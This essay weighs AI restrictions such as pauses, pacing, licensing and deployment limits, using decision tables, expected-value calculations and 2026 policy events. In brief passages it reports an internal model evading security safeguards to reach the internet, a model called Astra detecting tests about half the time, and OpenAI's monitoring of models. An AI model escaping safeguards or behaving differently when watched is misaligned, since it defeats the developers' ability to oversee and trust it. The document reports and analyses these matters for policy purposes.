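# What restrictions on AI cost and gain in different possible futures

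## Kinds of restriction and a table of possible futures

Restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) are rules or agreements that delay, limit or set conditions on the development or use of AI systems. Governments impose some by law, and companies adopt others voluntarily. The usual reason for them is fear of a catastrophe. People might lose control of a system more capable than themselves, or someone might use an AI system to build a biological weapon. The usual objection is that the same systems could cure diseases and make people richer, so restricting them also does harm. Some developers accept both points. *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it outgrows people.

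A government has to choose a restriction before anyone knows whether AI progress will stall, go well or end in disaster. A policy that is pure waste in one of these futures may prevent disaster in another. Supporters of restriction argue that losing a few years to a needless delay is much better than losing nearly everything to a catastrophe that could have been prevented. Opponents make the same kind of argument in reverse. Checking either argument requires first listing the available policies and the futures in which they might apply.

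### Four kinds of restriction

A pause is a halt to training or releasing more capable AI systems, either for a set period or indefinitely. In training, a developer builds a model's abilities by running it over vast amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI held back the training of its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

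Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that pacing lets training and technical progress continue but gives companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. Aligning a model means making it reliably do what its developers intend. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing more broadly, as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction, which can include a pause. Amodei's narrower sense is more useful for weighing the downsides of restrictions, since a halt and a slowdown have different downsides. Anthropic's example of pacing, according to Lotz, is an experimental 14-day wait between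 training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

Licensing requires a developer to get an authority's approval before training or releasing a system. China has a similar rule for releases, requiring a company to complete a filing with the regulator before it offers a generative AI service to the public, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had done so, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By contrast, the accord that the White House and six AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants the United States to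 go further and copy its aviation regulator, by requiring tests of the largest models and letting the government block the release of any that pose unacceptable risks.

A deployment limit allows a finished system to exist but restricts who may use it, or for what. Apple could not lawfully offer Apple Intelligence, the AI features it already sold on its devices elsewhere, to the Chinese public until it registered them in July 2026. Article 2 of the Chinese rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), exempts companies and research institutions that develop and apply the technology without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory may still run an unregistered model internally.

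The four kinds overlap in some cases. For example, Anthropic's 14-day wait formally limits the use of a finished model, but its purpose is to delay the next one.

### Policies as rows, futures as columns

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, normally uses a decision table to lay out a choice whose result depends on something unknown. The rows are the options, and the columns are the ways the world might turn out, called states of the world. Each cell holds the payoff of one option in one state.

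Richard Bradley's chapter *Decision Problems* illustrates this with a traveler who is due at an appointment and can walk or take a bus. In light traffic the bus arrives early, which is worth 3. In heavy traffic it arrives very late, which is worth 0. Walking gets the traveler there a little late in either case, which is worth 1. If heavy and light traffic are equally likely, the bus is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so the traveler should take it. Walking is better if the chance of heavy traffic is above two thirds.

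The figure of 1.5 is an expected value, or probability-weighted value. To get it, one multiplies each payoff in a row by the probability of its column and adds the products:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where p stands for the probability of each state and v for the payoff in it. The traveler will never actually get 1.5, only 3 or 0. The number is a way of ranking options before the facts are in, and the standard theory recommends the option that ranks highest.

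When only the comparison matters, we can subtract one row from every row, which sets that row to zero. With walking at zero, the bus scores 2 in light traffic and −1 in heavy traffic. Its weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as its lead over walking in the full calculation.

The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with an umbrella and a 60 percent chance of rain. If carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected value, 5 to 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected value, 4.4 to 4. Likewise, nearly everyone agrees that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a delay,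 but we can't choose between restrictions on that basis without estimating how many years of delay would be as bad as a catastrophe.

Payoffs also have to include opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. A pause needs little direct spending, so most of its cost is what people would have had without it. In his September essay, Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying research that leads to such cures is an opportunity cost. Companies bear a different kind. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards. But a rival gains the ground that OpenAI loses, so this loss does not belong in a table of costs to society.

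Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave the decision table its modern form, required its columns to be states that the choice neither causes nor makes more or less likely. The obvious table for an AI pause, with one column for "catastrophe" and one for "no catastrophe", breaks this rule because the purpose of the pause is to change the chance of catastrophe. Amodei (2026) objects to the same mistake in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

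We can avoid this problem by having each column describe how the world would respond to each policy. With two policies there are four possible patterns: catastrophe under neither policy, catastrophe only without the pause, catastrophe under both, and catastrophe only with the pause. The first pattern needs splitting in two, which makes five columns, because a pause gives up far more if AI would have been enormously useful than if it would have been of little use. Further splits are possible, but Bradley's test for an extra detail is whether the choice is sensitive to it and whether anyone is in a position to judge it.

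### Five futures for a two-year pause

The example compares no restriction with a two-year pause that an authority imposes on every developer within its reach. Companies acting alone face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, although all would do better if they held back together.

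The pause in the example is also a much stronger measure than anything companies have tried, since it delays more capable AI by two years wherever the authority's rules apply. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which that delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect.

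One unit is one year of the benefits that powerful, safe AI would bring. A catastrophe is a loss of 100 units. All the numbers are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it.

| | A: AI stalls | B: AI is powerful and safe | C: avertable catastrophe | D: catastrophe either way | E: backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Two-year pause | −0.2 | −2 | +100 | +1 | −100 |
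| No restriction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In future A, AI never becomes the transforming technology its builders expect. They base that expectation on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models become more generally capable as developers use more computing power. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if these laws hold for another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In future A the laws fail or stop paying off, so a pause delays some modest product improvements, at a cost of 0.2. The probability of 0.40 for this future may well be too high. Amodei says that progress has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026 because AI now does much of the work of building AI, and anyone convinced by this would have reason to move some of the 0.40 into the other columns.

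In future B, AI becomes powerful, nothing goes badly wrong, and the benefits arrive on the scale Amodei hopes for, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. A two-year pause delays all of this by two years, so the table entry is −2. This future is the most probable one in the table, and it accounts for most of the opportunity cost.

The case for pausing rests on future C. Without a restriction, developers build a system that they cannot control or that someone uses to cause mass harm. With the pause, they use the two years to find the fault and fix it. Amodei does not support a pause, but he believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Future C requires both that the danger is real and that two years are enough to deal with it, so its probability is well below the chance that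 AI is dangerous.

Future D has the same danger, but the problem behind it is harder, so the catastrophe still happens after the two-year pause ends and training resumes. Lifland gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. The AI Futures Project holds that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that nobody is a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligent system. Lifland concludes that governments should pause soon and use the time to negotiate a longer international slowdown. Even a pause that only postpones disaster gives people two more years of ordinary life. The payoff is +1 because each of those years is valued at half a year of life with powerful, safe AI.

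In future E, the pause itself does the damage. Careful developers would have managed the technology safely, but the pause holds them back while a less careful developer outside the authority's reach carries on and causes the catastrophe. Amodei gives a version of this as one of his reasons for opposing a halt: authoritarian states must not build AI first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his essay's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A two-year pause that covered only American companies would outlast that lead, unless it also slowed Chinese developers. Lifland and colleagues expect that it would slow them to some extent, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less that is worth stealing. The probability of future E therefore depends a good deal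 on whom the pause covers.

Public debate about AI risk tends to focus on the probability of catastrophe. In the table, that probability is 0.11 with no restriction (futures C and D) and 0.09 under the pause (futures D and E). Neither figure is enough to decide whether to pause. If someone puts the risk at 1 percent and thinks a two-year pause would avert all of it, the danger adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit to the case for pausing. If someone else puts the risk at 50 percent but thinks the pause would not change whether catastrophe happens, the danger adds only 0.50 × 1 = 0.5 units.

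So the choice depends on how much the policy changes the probability of catastrophe. The pause lowers it from 11 percent to 9, a net change that combines 6 cases in 100 where the pause prevents catastrophe with 4 where it causes one. A restriction with fewer ways to backfire could prevent most of those 6 catastrophes and cause fewer than 4.

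## The argument from unequal errors, and its mirror image

A government can restrict an AI system that would have been safe (a false alarm) or fail to restrict one that turns out to be dangerous (a missed alarm). The case for restriction rests on the claim that a missed alarm is far worse.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument for restriction has five premises:

1. Restricting AI needlessly has a bounded cost, and society can recover from it.
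2. Failing to restrict AI when a restriction was needed has an unbounded cost, and nobody can undo it.
3. The chance that a restriction is needed is not negligible.
4. The restriction would avert the catastrophe.
5. The restriction would not create a comparable danger of its own.

In debate, people tend to state the first two premises and leave the rest unstated. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation. KatjaGrace also defends premise 1 against the worry that a halt to AI might never end, comparing people with that worry to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. The post addresses premise 5 in one sentence, on the grounds that badly designed rules will mostly slow AI by accident and so do no more harm than overregulation.

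The argument needs all five premises. Without premise 4, the catastrophe happens whatever the government does, so its size is no reason to restrict. Without premise 5, both restricting and not restricting could lead to catastrophe, and the question becomes which is more likely to. If the "unbounded" loss in premise 2 were literally infinite, any chance of averting it, however small, would justify any restriction, which is the difficulty with Pascal's wager. With a finite loss, such as the 100 units in the table of futures, the probabilities still matter.

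### How low the bar should be

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends treating the two mistakes unequally as a basic rule of safety. The worse a possible failure is, he argues, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He borrows two examples from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack is so harmful. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both cases, the burden of proof is unequal because one mistake does more harm than the other. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set aside the danger from AI has to prove much more than someone who raises it.

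Price's main historical case is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. A NASA manager answered, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The seals failed and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests the standard of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the species.

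Challenger fits the five premises unusually well. Waiting for a warmer day would have sacrificed little, endangered nobody and removed the cause of the failure. A pause in AI development would not remove the cause of a failure by itself, because researchers would have to use the time to find and fix a fault they may not yet understand. The aviation standard is also of limited help, because airlines can meet it and still fly, so passengers give up very little for their safety. If AI developers needed a century to get the risk down to one in 10 million, the standard would rule out a century of benefits, and Price's rule doesn't settle whether the added safety would justify that loss. The rule covers when to take a danger seriously, but whether a particular restriction is a good response depends on premises 1, 4 and 5, which Price doesn't try to establish.

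Price answers one objection to the rule, known as Pascal's mugging. The objection is that if tiny probabilities of huge disasters count, we could never do anything, since someone can always describe a bigger disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That seems right as long as the experts who give those estimates deserve some trust.

### Costs that multiply and costs that add

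A second version of the argument comes from complexity theory, the study of systems whose many parts affect one another. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that damage in such systems can spread from one part to the next, as when a power cut brings down internet connections that the power grid itself needs. The harm from waiting for better evidence then often multiplies, while the losses from acting early often just add up. Suppose a harm doubles every week and a rule against it causes the same loss each week. After five weeks of waiting, the harm is 32 times as large, but five weeks of an unnecessary rule cause only five times the loss of one week.

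The same reasoning explains why governments close borders early in a pandemic, when they know least. Once the disease is widespread, they know much more about it, but closing the border achieves little. Kolt and colleagues think the case for strong intervention in AI could weaken over time in the same way, and that regulators should therefore sometimes act on incomplete information.

Kolt and colleagues give a modest example of early action, in which a regulator requires extra safeguards after the first results of red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to get dangerous behavior out of a model. The losses from such a rule plausibly just add up, but those from a two-year pause may compound, because advances in medicine or energy make further advances possible, and delaying the first ones delays everything built on them. They conclude only that a cost-benefit analysis can support precaution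 in certain cases, depending largely on how closely AI systems are connected to other systems. So their argument better supports early measures with small downsides than a long halt.

### Putting numbers on it

Some supporters of a pause calculate its expected value by assigning enormous values to the possible outcomes. One such calculation compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by 2034 with delaying it until 2100. It sets the value of a future without superintelligence at zero and measures every other outcome in dollars.

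| | Built by 2034 | Delayed until 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it goes right | 50% | 70% |
| Value if it goes right | $10²⁶ | $0.99 × 10²⁶ |
| Value if it goes wrong | −$10¹⁸ | −$10¹⁸ |
| Expected value | about $5 × 10²⁵ | about $7 × 10²⁵ |

The $10²⁶ is the economic output of a trillion present-day Earths. The loss of $10¹⁸ represents a trillion future lives at a million dollars each. The extra 66 years of disease and poverty cost $10²⁴, which is only 1 percent of the value of success.

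The result depends mostly on that 1 percent. If a 66-year delay loses so little, it is worthwhile once it raises the chance of success from 50 percent to just over 50.5 percent, and the calculation assumes a rise of 20 percentage points. The loss in the third row hardly matters, since it is a hundred-millionth of the gain. A catastrophe is so bad here because it destroys the good future, so a higher estimate of AI's benefits does not weaken the case for waiting.

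The calculation also holds under some changes to its assumptions. Setting the future without superintelligence at zero assumes that civilization reaches 2100 safely. If it might collapse from some other cause, waiting is worth less, but the chance of collapse would have to be about 28 percent to cancel the advantage of waiting. The assumption that a 66-year delay reduces the value of the future by only 1 percent is much more open to dispute. It may be reasonable for someone who counts all future generations equally, but most people alive today would be dead by 2100 and would lose nearly everything that AI could offer them.

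The table of futures for a two-year pause uses much smaller stakes, and the argument still works there if we grant premise 5. Granting it means leaving out future E, in which the pause itself causes the catastrophe. We can do that by moving its probability of 0.04 into future B, where AI is powerful and safe, which raises B to 0.49. The expected value of the pause, compared with no restriction, is then:

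0.40 × (−0.2) + 0.49 × (−2) + 0.06 × 100 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.99

The pause is a false alarm in futures A and B, which together have a probability of 89 percent. These false alarms subtract about 1.06 units from the pause's value. Future C, the avertable catastrophe, has a probability of only 6 percent but adds 6 units. The net gain is about equal to five years of the benefits of powerful, safe AI.

If we lower the probability of future C and raise that of B by the same amount, the gain from the two-year pause reaches zero when C has a probability of about 1.1 percent. So on these numbers, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of an avertable catastrophe is higher than that.

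That 1 percent covers only catastrophes that the pause would avert. If two years of extra safety work would avert one catastrophe in ten, the total risk would have to be about 10 percent for the pause to break even.

### The same argument in reverse

Opponents of restriction say that the harm from restricting AI is certain and the benefit speculative. People are dying now of diseases that AI could help cure, whereas the predicted catastrophe may never happen. On this view, the irreversible mistake is to let those people die while waiting for proof that AI is safe.

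The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, makes the most careful version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, so some 124 million would die during a two-year pause.

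Bostrom objects to comparing AI development with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe. Without superintelligence, he argues, people would go on dying from other technologies and ordinary causes, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so before long. The patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, though every month of waiting also carries a risk.

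In his simplest model, which compares building superintelligence now with never building it, building it is the better choice even if the risk that it kills everyone is as high as 97 percent. Under many of his assumptions, though, the best course is to move quickly until the technology is ready, then pause briefly before deploying it widely. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that the paper leaves out important factors. One is the interests of future generations. He notes that his 2003 work showed that, in theory, very long delays can be best if those generations count and the delays lower the risk of extinction.

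Even for people alive today, the harm from a pause is less certain than the argument implies. The deaths are certain, but an earlier AI system might not have prevented them. In future A, the system that could have found the cures never exists, and in futures C and D, the patients die in the catastrophe with or without a cure. Only in future B would they have lived without the pause. Even then, some of the 124 million would have died, because new treatments take years to test and distribute. Both sides are therefore multiplying a large loss by an uncertain probability.

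The table already includes a loss of 2 units for the delay in future B. For the mirror argument to reverse the result with everything else unchanged, the loss from a two-year delay in that future would have to exceed 12 units. The loss could be that large if the pause lasted far longer than planned, or if the deaths of people who were waiting carried much more weight than they do in the table.

A good reason to count them for more is that, although society may be able to recover from a delay (premise 1), a person who dies during it cannot. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have more reason to want AI early than the young and healthy. But age alone doesn't settle what someone should want. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, writes at the age of 58 that the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of living to 65, and he calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

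Some opponents of restriction add a moral point that the table leaves out. They say that a government that forbids research is blocking a cure, much as someone with a gun might keep a surgeon from operating, and that this is worse than failing to help. Their critics answer that the disease, not the government, kills the patient, and that nobody is entitled to the results of research not yet done. If the distinction between doing harm and failing to help matters, it also counts against developers, because a company that releases a dangerous system puts people at risk without their consent.

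Another objection is that a rule of delaying large changes because we can't undo them would have delayed the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress. Supporters of a pause can reply that we know only in hindsight that industrialization went well, and that caution might have been reasonable at the time. I doubt that this reply is enough to answer the objection.

The same reply would justify delaying almost any invention. A better answer is that premises 1 and 2 do not support a pause by themselves. Supporters also have to name a specific catastrophe that is reasonably likely and that the extra time would help avert, and hardly anyone could have done that for the steam engine.

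### Where the two sides disagree

**Premise 1.** The sharpest dispute is over whether a pause would end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on steady improvement in computer chips and rapid growth in investment. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so a pause would probably scare investors away and be hard to reverse. The post also holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

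Suppose that losing the benefits of AI forever is as bad as a catastrophe, at −100. Each percentage point of probability that the pause becomes permanent then reduces the table's gain of 4.99 in future B by about half a unit, so a probability of about 10 percent would eliminate it. But a loss of investment is less severe than a permanent end to AI. By wolajacy's own account, chips would keep improving, which would make it cheaper to restart later.

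**Premise 2.** Hardly anyone denies that human extinction would be irreversible. Bostrom challenges the comparison, since he thinks everyone now living would also die in a world without superintelligence. Whether that makes the two losses similar depends largely on how much future generations count.

**Premise 3.** Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book finds that their thesis rests on three questions they do not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. These gaps are a serious problem for the book, which treats doom as almost certain, but less of a problem for premise 3, which requires only that the chance of doom is not negligible. Open questions are a poor reason to think the chance is negligible. President Trump goes further and calls fears of AI endangering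 humanity overblown, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).

**Premise 4.** People who disagree about a pause may share the same values and differ only on how much it would achieve. Someone might reject a five-year delay that lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points but seriously consider one that lowered it by 10 points. In the table's units, the first delay gains 0.001 and the second gains 10, while either loses at most about 5, so a supporter of pausing could agree with both judgments. Amodei believes that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the AI Futures Project thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years. Both are claims about this premise.

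A restriction also has to change what developers do. In TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, the security specialist John Strand doubts that meaningful restrictions can work unless governments and the major laboratories move in the same direction. He says the United States and China both have enormous incentives to keep going.

**Premise 5.** Trump's main objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has proposed negotiating a freeze with China, which would answer that objection if China agreed and kept to it. Smaller AI companies object for a different reason. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute whose model is about six months behind the leaders, told NPR that under an industry-wide freeze whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market. Much of what the smaller companies lost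 would go to the larger ones, so only part of it would be a cost to society, although customers may face higher prices and worse products. This loss is far smaller than a catastrophe, so it belongs with the costs in premise 1. The calculation that produced 4.99 left out the possibility that a less careful developer takes the lead during a pause, which could be as bad as the disaster the pause was meant to prevent.

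## What a restriction costs in each future

Almost every restriction has some cost in every future, usually a small one, because people have to write, enforce and obey the rules. The large cost that opponents of a pause have in mind, years without new cures or faster growth, arises only if AI would have delivered those things. Premise 1 of the argument for restriction, that a needless restriction has a bounded cost, therefore covers two kinds of cost, which an estimate has to treat differently.

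### Sure costs and contingent costs

A sure cost is one that a restriction imposes in every future. Sure costs include inspectors' salaries, the computing power that developers spend on monitoring their models, and the loss of any existing system that the restriction takes away. A contingent cost arises only in some futures. For example, a pause delays a cancer drug only if a more capable AI would have helped to find it.

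A sure cost counts in full in the expected value, because it appears in every column of the table and the probabilities add up to 1. A contingent cost counts only in proportion to the probability of the futures where it arises:

expected cost = S + p₁K₁ + p₂K₂ + … + pₙKₙ

Here S is the sure cost, p is the probability of each future and K is the contingent cost in it.

The expected cost of the two-year pause is 0.98 units, with 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 from future B (AI is powerful and safe) and 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08 from future A (AI stalls). The table leaves out costs that occur in every future, such as enforcement and compliance. If these came to 0.1 units, they would raise the expected cost by the full 0.1. That is more than future A adds, even though the loss in future A is twice as large, because future A has only a 40% chance of happening.

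The table also leaves out a loss in the dangerous futures, C (avertable catastrophe) and D (catastrophe either way). In both, developers would release several weaker systems before the one that causes the disaster, and those systems would do some good. A pause delays that good, and some people would die before it reached them. If this loss is worth 0.2 units, as in future A, the payoff falls from 100 to 99.8 in C and from 1 to 0.8 in D, and the expected cost of the pause rises by 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.022 units. The loss can't grow very large if the catastrophe is near, because without the pause the catastrophe would soon end those benefits too.

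Some restrictions cost little because they don't change what anyone does. A ban on training more capable models costs almost nothing if nobody can train one. This is partly true of Future A. If more computing power stopped producing better models, companies would cut back their largest training runs anyway, and the pause might cost even less than 0.2. Rules that apply only above a set amount of computing power are meant to keep costs low in a similar way, by leaving everyone below that amount unaffected. But a rule that never changes what anyone does can't avert a catastrophe, and companies may still have to file paperwork to comply with it.

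The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has tried to find measures that have few downsides in every future. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues require each measure to have few downsides or clear benefits even if AI never automates AI research and the feared risks don't appear. Each measure should also slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Their proposals cover matters such as transparency, government expertise and technology for verifying international agreements. Most of them have few downsides because they prepare for a slowdown without imposing one. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of a slowdown itself would outweigh its downsides.

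### Taking away a system that people already use

Unlike a training pause, which leaves existing systems running, a deployment limit can take away a system people already use. Its users lose the benefits from the first day, however AI might later have developed. Economists had a chance to measure this loss when Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other countries from the change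 in Italy. This removes the effect of anything that affected programmers across Europe at the same time, such as a holiday.

Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days, equivalent to about one lost working day each, and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose over the same period. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that people adapted quickly but that adapting disrupted their work.

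A later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7 percent. That figure is an average over the whole Italian sample, including people who evaded the ban, so productivity probably fell more among those who lost access. For instance, if a quarter of the sample had kept using ChatGPT with no loss, the fall for the rest would be 11.6 percent.

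The two estimates are far apart, and neither measures the effect of losing AI altogether. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that the ban covered ChatGPT but not every coding tool built on a language model, so programmers could switch. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time. Companies have since built AI models into their products and internal systems, so a sudden withdrawal would be more disruptive now.

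The US government ordered such a withdrawal in June 2026. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national, anywhere, use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. Officials worried that a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, could let people use Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software.

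Anthropic switched off both models for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. The department lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available during the shutdown. Users therefore lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model for nearly three weeks. Few customers had had time to reorganize their work around Fable 5, which had come out only days before the order. Anthropic still objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw, in a statement quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign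 access*.

Businesses also had compliance costs. Mondaq advised them to trace every internal tool, including automated ones, that might send requests to the two models, and to reroute or disable it. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) calls the shutdown commercially costly but gives no figure. It adds that neither Anthropic nor the government explained which technical changes satisfied officials, which makes it hard to judge what the public got in return.

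Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had instead limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations from the start. Those organizations could use it, for example, to find and fix flaws in their own software. Everyone else went without its benefits, but nobody had to rebuild a system that depended on it. If the disruption in Italy came mainly from having to adapt, as the quick recovery suggests, then withholding a model does less harm than recalling it.

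A limit on particular uses can have even smaller drawbacks. When someone asks Fable 5 certain questions about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic routes the request to Opus 4.8. Most users never notice, but the limit hinders people with legitimate questions, such as security engineers. Some users have complained that the safeguards are too broad.

### What OpenAI's pause cost

OpenAI offers a rare inside view of what a training pause costs. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety framework calls critical.

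After the two weeks, the largest planned training run stayed on hold while OpenAI ran smaller ones. The company also stopped many research tasks in which a model could run code or reach the internet, and let them resume only after moving them to more secure systems. It said the stricter standards required a lot of engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its research, but it didn't give a dollar figure.

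OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors, which is only part of what the company runs. The system checks a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI bears the expense of the extra computing power whether or not Astra ever misbehaves.

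False alarms can also cause delays. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

The pause did not settle whether Astra was safe. Rodriguez says in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the model could detect about half the time that researchers were testing it, so its good behavior in tests proved little. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. A pause can therefore have all its drawbacks without producing the knowledge that would justify it.

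A pause on every developer would also affect the wider economy, because companies would build fewer data centers. The country would lose less output than the canceled spending suggests, since part of that spending goes to imported equipment and some of the workers and money would move to other projects. Data centers also run existing models, so a training pause would stop only part of this construction.

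In future A, canceling data center construction might even save money. Building a data center adds to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, even if AI then stalls and the data center never earns back its cost.

### What a delay costs if AI is safe

The cost is much larger in future B. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organization RAND, estimates it in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), using a model of long-run growth to compare two economies up to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps human workers and researchers. In "Agent World", it can replace them and copy itself, so the number of workers and researchers no longer depends on the human population.

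The model has many uncertain inputs, such as how much computing power it takes to run one AI worker. Sytsma ran it 1,000 times with different values. On average, Tool World grew by 2.0 percent a year and Agent World by 5.8 percent. By 2045, the Agent World economy was about 3.6 times as large. In 2 percent of the runs, Tool World did slightly better, because the AI workers were inefficient and there was too little computing power to run many of them.

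To price a delay, Sytsma asks what it would be worth to reach the point where AI workers can copy themselves one year sooner. The economy would then be a year further along its growth path in every later year. The value is the sum of those yearly gains, with later gains counting for less:

value = Σ (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Y is output in a given year, t is the number of years from now, and r is the discount rate, which shrinks later gains. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the median result is 60 percent of one year's GDP, or about 5 percent for each month. For the United States, that monthly figure is $1.4 trillion. A month's delay would cost roughly the same.

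If every month of delay cost the same $1.4 trillion, a two-year pause would cost about 1.2 times annual GDP. But the model assumes that developers have solved the safety problems, so this estimate applies only in future B. That future has a probability of 0.45, so it adds 0.45 × 1.2 = 0.54 of a year's GDP to the pause's expected cost.

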